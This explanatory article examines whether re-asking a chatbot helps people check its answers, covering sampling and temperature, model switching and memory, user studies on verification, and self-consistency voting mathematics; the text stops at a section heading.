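# Re-asking a chatbot as a way to check its answers

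## What happens when a chatbot is asked the same thing twice

Re-asking means checking a chatbot's answer by getting another one. A person who doubts an answer may regenerate it, repeat the question in a new conversation, rephrase it, type "are you sure?", or ask a different company's chatbot, and then compare the answers. Much of the appeal is that this takes seconds and requires no knowledge of the subject. It is less clear whether people end up with correct answers more often or only with answers they find easier to believe, and this depends largely on how the second answer is produced.

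### Why the answers differ

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to assign a probability to each token that could come next. The software then picks one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, a process called sampling, and adds it to the text. This repeats until the answer is complete. Suppose that after the words "The treaty came into force in", the model assigns 60% to 1994, 30% to 1995 and 10% to 1996 (treating each year as one token). About six readers in ten will get 1994 and three will get 1995, and both answers will sound equally fluent.

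Developers can make these odds more or less even with a setting called the temperature. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the three years in the example have probabilities of about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they have about 47%, 33% and 19%. A Microsoft employee replying to a question from Tiwari (2024) about building a "regenerate" button said the setting ranges from 0 to 2, with a default of 1. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which makes the output steadier but no more accurate. If the treaty actually came into force in 1995, a chatbot at temperature zero would give the wrong year every time.

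Small differences grow because each token depends on everything before it. Even if the most likely token had a 99% chance of being chosen at every step, a 200-token answer would consist entirely of those tokens only about 13% of the time. Most of this variation is harmless because only the wording changes. Someone checking an answer needs to know how often the conclusion changes. A fresh draw is a new answer that the model generates from the question alone, without seeing any earlier answer. Single-answer accuracy, or p, is the probability that a fresh draw is correct. It depends on both the model and the question, and it can't be determined from a single reply.

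Temperature zero does not remove all the variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the rest to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the sums. The number of other people using the service at that moment can therefore change which of two almost tied tokens is chosen. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that continues with "eggs" on one run and "butter" on another, and cites measurements in which accuracy on a set of test questions changed by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

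Engineers know how to suppress this variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, and found that higher-precision arithmetic removed nearly all of the variation in the leading token's probability. Thinking Machines showed how to rewrite the calculations so that batch size no longer affects the result. But these fixes are not universal, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes the same prompt producing different text depending on whether the server handled it alone or in a batch. Someone using a chat app cannot tell whether an answer changed because of rounding or ordinary sampling, but the distinction hardly matters for checking an answer.

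### What else can change between two tries

Other causes matter more because the second answer then comes from a different input or a different model. A chatbot that searches the web answers partly from the pages it retrieves, and a second search may retrieve different ones. The search terms can also vary with the user, since ChatGPT can include remembered details such as location or diet in the query, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

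The same menu name can refer to different models. In early December 2026, "Latest" in the ChatGPT menu meant GPT-6.2, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, and it will presumably mean a different model in time. One name can also cover several models at once. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 to the app in October, it gave Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers a model called Sol and announced a different one, Luna, for the Free and Go plans, according to the app's change log, *ChatGPT — 更新紀錄*. Re-asking many times can also lead to a change of model, because each try on a limited model uses up some of the allowance. ChatGPT may continue with another model when a subscriber reaches a limit on the deeper "Thinking" settings, and on the $200 plan it switches automatically once the weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro runs out.

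Updates are harder to notice when the model's name stays the same. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes to GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026, GPT-5.3 Instant in March and GPT-5.5 Instant in May. Anthropic is more open about one kind of switch. When its safety filters block a request to a Claude Fable model, the app may rerun it on an Opus model, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says users will see a notice and a label on the answer. The model menu then stays on Opus, so anyone who asks again in that conversation gets a less capable model unless they switch back.

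Many current chatbots are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, trying steps and correcting them. The model samples this reasoning too, so two runs can reach the same answer by different routes or reach different answers. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that one model would give ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers both instant replies and deeper reasoning, with a slider for the amount of thinking. The same slider position may not always produce the same amount. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time on two settings and, by mistake, on a third, "Extended", which it restored on 4 February. Someone who asked a hard question on Extended on 9 January and again two days later was comparing a longer piece of reasoning with a shorter one.

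Some chatbots also re-ask the question themselves without showing the user. Google's Deep Think mode, for example, explores several lines of thought in parallel and can combine them before it replies, so the answer the user sees may already be a selection from many. GPT-6 Pro has been able to run several agents in parallel since October 2026, but they work on different parts of a task, so they don't provide a second opinion on any of it.

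The user's own history can also affect the second answer. With memory on, ChatGPT can bring past chats, saved notes, standing instructions, files and connected email into a new conversation, and OpenAI warns that the list of sources under an answer may not show every factor that shaped it. Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes it as saving topics during a chat so that the next conversation can start from them. Google turned on personalisation from past chats by default when it brought the feature to Gemini users in Canada. So a person who writes in one chat that their landlord is surely in the wrong may not get an independent view by opening another. ChatGPT draws on history only when doing so is likely to improve the response, but a chat about the same question ten minutes earlier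 is an obvious candidate.

### What the model has in view

Whether a second answer is independent of the first depends on the text the model receives with the question, and that text differs a good deal between the common ways of re-asking.

| What the user does | What the model has in view | Is it a fresh draw? |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerates the first answer in a chat | The question, plus any memory and standing instructions | Yes, apart from the memory |
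| Regenerates a later answer | The question and the conversation before it, without the rejected answer | Only if nothing earlier bears on the question |
| Repeats the question in a new chat | The question, plus any memory and standing instructions | Yes, apart from the memory |
| Challenges the answer ("are you sure?") | The whole conversation, including the answer and the user's doubt | No |
| Rewords the question in the same chat | Both wordings and the first answer | No |
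| Rewords the question in a new chat | The new wording, plus any memory | Yes, but of a slightly different question |
| Switches model within a chat | Usually the conversation so far | Depends on the control |
| Asks another company's chatbot | Whatever the user types or pastes there, plus that product's own memory | Yes, from another model, unless the user pastes in the first answer |

Cloudscape Design System's *Response regeneration* (2025), Amazon Web Services' guidance for people who build chat software, explains that regenerating an answer replays exactly the same input with a new round of sampling. This keeps the earlier conversation and deletes any messages that came after the old answer. Typing "try again" instead adds a new message, which the model interprets in context, with the old answer still there. The two look interchangeable to a user, but typing "try again" is closer to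 challenging the old answer than to sampling a new one.

Some products depart from this pattern. *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?*, by Dartmouth College's research computing staff, describes a regenerate menu with "Add Details" and "More Concise" beside "Try Again". The first two pass an instruction to the model. ChatGPT's "Branch in a new chat" command continues the old chat from a chosen point rather than starting fresh, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* explains. The programming assistant Copilot lets users retry with a different model, which gets the same prompt and all previous conversation context (GitHub, 2025). That is a fair way to compare two models on one task, but if the user introduced a mistaken premise three messages earlier, both models will work from it. Asking for more effort in words may also do less than people expect. On the Plus and Pro plans, according to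 OpenAI, telling ChatGPT to "think harder" does not change its thinking level.

Some chat settings let a user get close to a fresh draw. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes an "Unpersonalized" option that leaves out memory, custom instructions and plugins, which the user must choose before sending the first message. Claude's nearest equivalent, the incognito chat, does not use memory, but Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* notes that profile preferences and custom styles still reach the model. With either option, web results or a change of model can still affect the answer.

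### Three jobs for a second answer

People who re-ask may want a warning that an answer could be wrong. If two answers give different years for the same treaty, at least one is wrong, so the reader has a reason to look further but doesn't yet know which year is right. People may also want a right answer to replace a wrong one, or a way to decide which of several conflicting answers to believe. A method can work well for one of these purposes and fail at the others.

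Suppose the chance p of a correct answer to a question is 0.7, and two fresh draws are independent. Both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time. In the remaining 42% exactly one is right, and it is equally likely to be the first or the second. A user who always adopts the newer answer is therefore still right 70% of the time. The second draw is more useful as a warning, since the answers conflict in at least 42% of cases. But it gives no warning when both draws are wrong in the same way, and when they conflict it doesn't show which is right. To decide that, the user needs something else, such as a rule for counting answers or a reliable source.

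Re-asking deserves attention because it is a form of human oversight, which in AI safety and policy means people checking what AI systems produce. Official oversight has audits and review boards, but a person who asks a chatbot about a tax deduction or a drug interaction usually has neither, and is often the last check before someone files the return or takes the pill.

Re-asking a chatbot is a much less formal check than the ones professionals use. When OpenAI introduced its o3-pro model in June 2025, it used a "4/4 reliability" test, which counted a question as solved only if the model answered it correctly in all four attempts. This is a demanding standard, since a model with a 90% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt would pass only about 66% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. OpenAI also fixed the number of attempts and the rule for combining them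 in advance. An ordinary user has neither and can stop after any number of answers, for any reason.

The user may not have a record of earlier answers. In Gemini, users can move between versions of a response with the arrows below it, but they can generate new versions only for the latest response in a chat, according to Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*. On OpenAI's forum, ZhurinovBeket complained in *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?* that earlier answers vanished after a retry, and a reply confirmed that the current button replaces the old response. A temporary chat without personalisation is the cleanest way to get a fresh answer from ChatGPT, but it doesn't appear in the user's history unless the user saves it. Someone who tries five times and keeps the fifth answer may end up with only that answer on the screen, and a colleague who receives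 it can't tell that there were four others, or whether they agreed.

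## When people doubt a chatbot, and how they check it

Most people who use chatbots say they check the answers at least some of the time, but their behavior is harder to study. Chat logs contain what users typed, but not their reasons or anything they looked up elsewhere. Surveys can cover every kind of check, but the responses depend on memory and on how careful people like to think they are. In a few small studies, researchers watched people deal with chatbot answers that the researchers knew to be right or wrong. Only these studies can help show whether the checking worked.

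### Repeats and corrections in chat logs

WildChat is a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to people who agreed to share their chats. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to sort these users' messages into five groups.

| Type of message | Share of user messages | Example |
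|---|---|---|
| Opening request | 27.07% | A request for 20 summer camp themes |
| New request | 40.40% | A different phrase to translate |
| Retry with feedback | 26.51% | A request for 20 more themes, this time creative ones |
| Retry without feedback | 4.77% | Another request for 20 more |
| Praise | 1.25% | "Thank you" |

Excluding opening requests, about 6.5% of messages were plain repeats and about 36% were retries with feedback. After the fifth turn, retries with feedback made up 83% of user messages.

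Many of these retries probably had nothing to do with doubt. The examples that Jin and colleagues print are about length, creativity and the number of ideas, not facts. GPT-4o had no category for questioning whether an answer was true, and it was given the user's first request and the later message but not the chatbot's reply. It would probably have grouped "are you sure?" with complaints that an essay was too short, and it could have counted a thorough rewording of the question as a new request. People often ask for another try, but these percentages don't measure how many of them suspected a mistake.

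*When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in an AI assistant for creative work. Users reformulated their requests more often in its chat (44.4%) than when they searched a gallery of results (33.1%). Reformulating in the gallery meant that the results were irrelevant, but in the chat it mostly meant that the user wanted to change what the assistant had made, such as to "make it bluer".

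The logs also miss much of the re-asking that produces a fresh answer. WildChat records the text of each conversation, the time, the user's state and country, and a scrambled version of their internet address, but it does not record when someone presses a regenerate button. A question repeated in a new chat looks like an unrelated conversation, and one pasted into another company's chatbot does not appear at all. Researchers can try to link a person's chats through the scrambled address. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, did this but treats the results for individual users with caution. A newer version of WildChat runs to July 2025, but the same study used only conversations from before September 2024 because the later months contain large, irregular spikes in activity. People may behave differently with today's reasoning models, which make fewer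 simple mistakes.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used a Claude model to classify 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. In 85.7% of them, the user built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one and moving on. The sample excluded single exchanges, so it omits people who took the first answer and left.

Refining an answer is also different from checking it. When Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, an app or a piece of code, users were 9.7 percentage points more likely to refine the work, but 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning. Perhaps they assumed the work was correct because it looked finished. Anthropic also points out that users may have tested it outside the conversation, for example by running the code.

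### What people say they do

Surveys can cover the checks people make outside the chat. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 YouGov poll of 1,000 American adults who used an AI product such as ChatGPT or Gemini at least once a month. Of these, 947 said they verified answers some of the time, 39 said never and 14 said always. The most common checks were looking for more information online, reading the sources the chatbot gave and seeing what other internet users had said. The two least common were comparing answers from several chatbots and asking the chatbot to rate its own confidence.

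The poll's seven kinds of check did not include regenerating an answer, asking "are you sure?" or rewording the question, so it did not measure how many people asked the same chatbot again. It does show that few people regularly consulted a second chatbot in early 2025.

Among respondents' reasons for checking answers, 58.5% wanted to be sure of the facts for themselves, 52.2% wanted to be sure before passing them on, and 38.9% said they checked when the stakes were high. About 81% had come across at least one inaccurate answer in the previous month. Even so, when respondents rated whether they assume answers are accurate until proven otherwise, they averaged 3.10 on a five-point scale, close to the middle.

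Effort may explain part of this. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people, one of whom said she probably wouldn't open a source if she was in a rush. She took a high confidence rating to mean the system had already done the checking for her.

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent users and found no sign that people who trusted the chatbot more checked it less. Respondents rated how much they generally trusted the chatbot's answers and whether they double-checked information before acting on it. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17), where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means that checking falls in a perfect straight line as trust rises. After Pyae removed five people who had given the same response to every item, the correlation was −0.12, still too small to distinguish from zero in a sample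 of this size. Pyae compares checking to proofreading, which people do routinely whether or not they expect to find an error.

This may be truer of the people in the sample than of others, because more than half were aged 18 to 24, about 70% were students, and three-quarters came from computing or engineering. The survey also measured each attitude with a single question. Such measurements tend to be noisy, which makes real correlations look weaker. The 67% who said they double-check could have meant anything from reading a textbook to asking the same chatbot again.

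### Checking as a personal habit

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong, and the questions with wrong answers were chosen at random for each participant. Participants could write to the chatbot, click a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source, including other chatbots. With their consent, a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

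The researchers chose questions that chatbots and search engines often get wrong. One asked which country has the largest forested area per person. The correct answer at the time was Suriname, but many sources give French Guiana, which is a territory, not a country. The chatbot's wrong answer to each question was the most common misleading one in the search results. The researchers got both the right and the wrong answers by sampling the same model, GPT-4.1, repeatedly, so sampling it again could change the answer.

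Most participants either checked every time or not at all. Eighty-two people visited websites other than AI tools on all six questions, 63 never visited any, and 54 visited them on only some questions. AI sources, which included other chatbots and Google's AI summaries, were less popular, and 59% of participants never opened one. About 60% never wrote to the chatbot on the page.

Yazan and colleagues modelled who checked and when, and found that checking varied greatly between people but hardly at all between questions. Participants were somewhat more likely to visit ordinary websites when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. But whether the chatbot was wrong made no detectable difference to any of the three kinds of checking.

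Participants described themselves as more selective than this. When the researchers asked how they had decided what to trust, 115 said they checked under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. About half that number varied their use of ordinary websites. Some of the others may have varied their use of AI tools instead, but people seem to check more from habit than they realise.

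Trust mattered here, unlike in Pyae's survey. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit ordinary websites and less likely to consult another AI source, but more likely to write to the chatbot in front of them. The survey could have found no effect of trust because it asked about double-checking in general. If trust makes people ask the same chatbot again but search the web less, the two effects could cancel out. The experiment measured trust only at the end, though, so the chatbot's performance during the task may have influenced it.

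Doubt about the chatbot was a poor guide to its mistakes. When participants thought a question was hard for the chatbot, they were less likely to accept a wrong answer (overreliance) but more likely to reject a right one (underreliance). Across all questions, doubt was associated with slightly lower participants' accuracy. Participants rated the difficulty after answering, so some may have become doubtful because a search contradicted the chatbot.

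Half the conditions used a warm version of the chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. When the answer was wrong, the odds of people agreeing with the warm version were about twice those of agreeing with the neutral one. The two groups did not differ detectably in how much they checked.

### What a second AI source was worth

Yazan and colleagues report that people who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, while those who used ordinary websites were not. This pattern changes when the results are split by whether the chatbot's first answer was right.

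| Source consulted | First answer right | First answer wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other AI sources | 0.53 (p = .019) | 0.11 (p = .329) | 0.20 (p = .008) |
| Ordinary websites | −0.14 (p = .430) | 0.08 (p = .585) | −0.03 (p = .663) |
| The same chatbot, by message | 0.17 (p = .280) | 0.22 (p = .112) | 0.20 (p = .006) |

The first number in each cell shows how strongly use of the source was associated with choosing the correct option, after adjusting for factors such as trust and familiarity with the topic. A value of 0.53 means that one standard deviation more visits, or roughly two extra pages, was associated with about 1.7 times the odds of a correct answer. A value of 0.11 corresponds to about 1.1 times the odds. The p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if there were none, and researchers usually look for a value below .05.

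So the association with other AI sources was clear when the chatbot had been right, but not when it had been wrong. This matters because people check mainly to catch wrong answers. Someone who accepted everything the chatbot said would already be correct on the half of the questions it got right, so a second source could improve their score only on the other half. The experiment did detect a possible benefit worth having, but it was for people who might otherwise have rejected a correct answer.

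The wrong answers in this experiment were also unusually hard to catch, because the researchers had picked errors that were common online and that another AI tool could easily repeat. A second source might more easily catch an error that came from a chatbot misreading the question.

The difference between the two halves is uncertain, because the gap between 0.53 and 0.11 is about 1.6 times its standard error and the usual threshold for statistical significance is about 2. This is a rough calculation that treats the halves as independent. The result for wrong answers is also compatible with a modest benefit, up to about 1.4 times the odds. The study therefore didn't detect a rescue effect, but it can't rule one out.

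The positive result also doesn't show that the second source made people more accurate. Participants chose whether to check, and those who sought out AI tools may have been more patient or better at weighing evidence. Yazan and colleagues tested part of this by separating differences between people from differences within each person. People who visited more AI sources on average were more accurate (0.29, p < .001), but when someone visited more than they usually did for a particular question, they were no more accurate on it (0.00, p = .978).

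If visiting another AI tool directly improved people's answers, we would expect them to do at least somewhat better on the questions where they visited one more often. They didn't, which suggests that the association reflects the kind of person who checks. But people may look further when they find a question hard, and this could hide a real benefit. To find out, an experiment would have to decide at random who gets a second answer, as studies that show people several answers at once can do. Yazan and colleagues nevertheless suggest other AI tools as an alternative way to verify answers, which goes further than their results support.

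Messaging the original chatbot was the closest thing in the experiment to re-asking in the same conversation. People tended to do slightly better on questions where they sent it more messages than they usually did (0.15, p = .037). However, the analysis did not separate challenges from requests for sources, and one result of this size among so many could be chance. On any given question, at least three-quarters of participants sent no messages.

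The tracking gives the study an advantage over surveys, but it also limited who took part. Most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension. The extension recorded which pages people opened but not what was on them, so the researchers can't say how often a second AI tool gave the right answer.

### Checking answers to health questions

Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025), in *Blending Queries and Conversations*, also found little connection between checking and being right. They gave 22 people a web search engine and a GPT-3.5 chatbot side by side and asked each person four yes-or-no health questions, such as whether traction, which stretches the spine, helps low back pain. Participants thought aloud, and the researchers took the correct answers from Cochrane reviews, which summarise the medical evidence on a treatment.

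The researchers looked for four ways of verifying information: judging whether a source seemed trustworthy, deciding which of several sources was best, looking for a consensus, and comparing a claim with what the participant already knew. Across all 88 sessions, the correlation between using at least one of these and giving the right answer was 0.03. Judging the source was the most common method and took the least effort, since a familiar name was often enough.

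Checking may still have helped, because people checked more on the harder questions, where they were more likely to be wrong anyway. Comparing the tools raises the same problem. Participants were right in 77% of sessions with web search alone, 76% with the chatbot alone and only 47% with both, but they tended to use both when they knew little about the topic. With only 88 sessions, the study could also have missed a modest benefit. The chatbot was an old model that gave no links to its sources, which made its answers harder to verify than those of many current products.

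The effect on confidence is more worrying, because after searching, participants were much surer of conclusions that were usually wrong. The share who were right about whether antioxidants help with female subfertility fell from 64% to 36%, while average confidence rose from 1.4 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale. On the traction question, the share who were right fell from 59% to 14%, while confidence rose from 2.1 to 5.5. The first answers were mostly guesses, so the fall in accuracy is less striking than it looks.

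Participants used only the chatbot in 17 sessions, and in 16 of those the researchers saw no verification. In the other, a participant asked the chatbot which studies showed that antioxidants help with subfertility, and ended up with the right answer. Nobody else in the study checked the chatbot by asking it again.

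## Taking the most common of several answers

When several fresh draws conflict, the simplest way to choose between them is to keep the most common answer. AI researchers call this self-consistency. It involves taking n fresh draws on the same question, extracting the final answer from each without the reasoning, and keeping the most frequent one, with some rule for breaking ties.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They used models that wrote out their reasoning before answering, and expected sound reasoning to reach the same answer by several routes while mistakes led to different wrong answers. In one of their examples, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he rode between the stops. At temperature zero,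 Google's PaLM-540B left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two sampled answers reached 25, one by subtracting 20 and 15 from 60 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45.

Only the final answers are counted, so the most common answer can be right even when the reasoning behind it contains errors. PaLM's sampled answers correctly said that Albany, Georgia is not the most populous Albany in the United States, but they gave slightly wrong populations. Someone who plans to repeat the explanation still has to check it.

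The accuracy of the vote also depends on how answers are extracted, since "0.5" and "1/2" should count as the same vote. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, tried a cruder way of extracting answers from one small model's maths solutions. The cruder method found no usable answer in 36.5% of the solutions, and the accuracy of the vote fell from 54.9% to 37.4%.

### The gains in 2022 and since

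Wang and colleagues compared the most common of 40 sampled answers with the single answer each model gave at temperature zero. The gain from voting varied across their test sets.

| Model | School maths problems (GSM8K) | Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) |
|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% to 7.3% | 51.4% to 55.7% |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% to 27.7% | 57.9% to 63.1% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% to 74.4% | 79.0% to 80.7% |
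| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% to 78.0% | 79.0% to 81.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the first few sampled answers, so Wang and colleagues suggest starting with five or ten. A chat user normally sees a sampled answer, which is a slightly different baseline from an answer at temperature zero. On a set of algebra questions, UL2 scored 23.6% at temperature zero and averaged 19.7% with one sampled answer. Taking the most common of five sampled answers gave 24.9%, which a chat user can more fairly compare with the 19.7%.

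Gains on newer models are usually smaller. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. The model scored 98% with one answer, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained only 0.4 percentage points on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, even with 20 answers. Loo had a second model read the answers and pick the most consistent one, rather than simply counting them. Flash-Lite's maths score reportedly dipped with more than 15 answers, which Loo takes as evidence that extra answers can do harm. But the Flash-Lite tests used only 250 questions, so 0.4 points is one question, and a slight dip could easily be chance.

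*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) better tests whether voting has stopped working. Althoubi drew eight answers to each question from downloadable models, some with reasoning switched on and some without. On MATH-500, the reasoning models were right about 95% of the time with one answer and gained 1.1 points from a vote of eight. The others started between 84% and 90% and gained 3.5 points. In both groups, voting closed about a quarter of the gap between starting accuracy and 100%. On four other test sets, it closed about 16% of that gap with reasoning and 9% without.

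Voting adds less to strong models partly because they make fewer mistakes, but that can't be the whole explanation. Gui and colleagues analysed stored answers from recent reasoning models to SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. The most common of nine answers was right between 39% and 66% of the time, depending on the model and its settings, which left plenty of room for improvement. Yet using seventeen answers instead of nine added only 0.19 to 0.56 percentage points.

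Weighting some votes more than others doesn't seem to help much. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by signs of the model's confidence, in 280 combinations of method, model and test set, and none was significantly better than a plain count. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

### Two possible answers

Condorcet's jury theorem explains when taking the most common answer helps. Suppose three or more voters (an odd number, to avoid ties) choose between two answers, and each independently has the same chance p of being right. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If p is below one half, the majority is less likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches zero as the number grows.

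Fresh draws from a chatbot can replace the voters. In the earlier example with p = 0.7, two draws were both right 49% of the time and conflicted 42% of the time. A third draw settles the conflict and is right 70% of the time, so a vote of three is right 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.7 = 78.4% of the time, compared with 70% for one answer. A vote of five is right 83.7% of the time.

With p = 0.4 the same sum gives 0.16 + 0.48 × 0.4 = 35.2%, so a vote of three is worse than one answer, and a vote of five is worse still at 31.7%. In general, a majority of n draws is right with probability

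Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where k is the number of right answers and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n draws are right. For three draws the change in accuracy simplifies to p(1 − p)(2p − 1). This is largest when p is about 0.79, where it adds 9.6 points.

When two answers conflict, each has one vote, and picking one at random leaves accuracy at p, just as always taking the newer answer did. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) proves that every even number of votes has this problem, so four votes are only as accurate as three, and six only as accurate as five. A fourth vote matters only if it turns a 2–1 lead into a tie, and it is as likely to erase a lead for the right answer as a lead for the wrong one.

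### More than two possible answers

When a question has many possible wrong answers, as most do, the right one can win without a majority, as long as it gets more votes than any other answer. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, prefer the term "plurality voting" for this reason, though many papers use "majority voting" for both. Across 104 combinations of model and test set, Gui and colleagues found that choosing the most common of nine answers gave the right answer more often than requiring a strict majority, by a median of 5.8 points.

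Taking the most common answer helps more when the wrong answers differ from one another. The collision index, c, is the probability that two wrong answers drawn independently to the same question are the same. With only two possible answers, c is 1. If each answer has a 40% chance of being right (p = 0.4), a vote of five is then right 31.7% of the time. If wrong answers never repeat, c is 0, and the right answer wins if it comes up at least twice. At the same 40% accuracy per answer, a vote of five is then right 71.5% of the time, counting a random pick when all five answers are different.

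Gui and colleagues give a clearer example with a pool of 20 stored answers, eight of them right. They pick nine from the pool at random and take a vote. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the twelve wrong answers are all the same, and 97.8% of the time if they are all different. A record of which answers were right would be identical in both cases, so knowing a model's accuracy isn't enough to predict how well voting will work. Real questions usually fall between these two cases, because models often make the same mistake more than once.

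With very many draws, the vote settles on whichever answer the model is most likely to give. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model with a probability of 0.3 of being right on each draw. The model is usually wrong, but the vote can still recover the right answer if the wrong ones are diverse enough. For this to happen, each wrong answer must have a probability below 0.3. Otherwise, extra draws will not help the right answer win, even though it will keep appearing.

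Voting can also throw away right answers. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, trained a small program to rank an 8-billion-parameter model's answers by frequency and other clues, such as length and closeness in meaning to the rest. On questions about people, places and works from Wikipedia, many of them obscure, the program did better with 18 answers than a plain vote did with 99, so the right answer must often have been among the 99 without being the most common.

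### Easy and hard questions together

A chatbot's accuracy on a test is an average over questions with very different values of p. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and p is 0.9 for half the questions and 0.4 for the other half.

| Votes | Easy half (p = 0.9) | Hard half (p = 0.4) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 66.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 65.4% |
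| 9 | 99.9% | 26.7% | 63.3% |
| Very many | towards 100% | towards 0% | towards 50% |

Taking the most common of three answers raises overall accuracy slightly, because accuracy rises more on the easy half of the questions than it falls on the hard half. Beyond three answers, accuracy on the easy half has almost no room to rise, while accuracy on the hard half keeps falling. By nine answers, overall accuracy is lower than with a single answer.

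Draws are independent for any one question, since no draw affects another. Across the whole test they are correlated, because whether one answer is right is evidence of how hard the question is. In this example, the second draw is right about 75% of the time when the first was right, and only 47% of the time when the first was wrong. Using the average, p = 0.65, in the jury formula treats the draws as independent across the whole test, and so wrongly gives 71.8% for three votes and steady improvement after that.

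At the extreme, a model could always be right on 65% of questions and always wrong on the rest. Its average accuracy would still be 65%, but voting would not change it. Liu shows that when a question has two possible answers, a vote of three responses can raise or lower a model's accuracy by at most half the rate at which two responses to the same question differ. When the small model Qwen2.5-7B judged whether a sentence answered a question, at the low temperature of 0.2, its two responses differed on about 0.6% of the questions. A vote of three could therefore shift its accuracy by at most about 0.3 percentage points.

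Voting can improve accuracy more when the answers vary more. Liu also had Llama 3.1-8B judge whether pairs of questions were duplicates. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2 made single answers less accurate, but a vote of five went from lowering accuracy by 0.06 points to raising it by 2.57. Part of that gain only makes up for the accuracy lost at the higher temperature, so it isn't in itself a reason to use a high temperature.

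In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) put four sets of multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5 and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. Accuracy often rose and then fell as they added votes. One set contained 500 claims to fact-check. On one claim, the right verdict had a probability of 67%, so more votes helped. On another, the right verdict had a probability of 34% and a wrong one had 56%, so with enough votes the wrong verdict was almost sure to win. When they separated easy questions, like the first claim, from hard ones, like the second, accuracy rose with more votes on the easy questions and fell on the hard ones.

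Accuracy can also fall before it rises. This may happen when the model has very little chance of getting the hard questions right, because a few votes soon eliminate that chance, while the gains on the easy questions come more slowly. Chen and colleagues could estimate the best number of votes from a small sample of questions, and for the mixed example above their formula gives about three. But the questions in the sample must have known answers, which a person asking about their own tax return doesn't have.

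Accuracy can fall as the number of draws increases, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* states that with self-consistency it "improves monotonically". That description does fit many of the 2022 results, in which 40 draws beat 20.

### Voting on hard science questions

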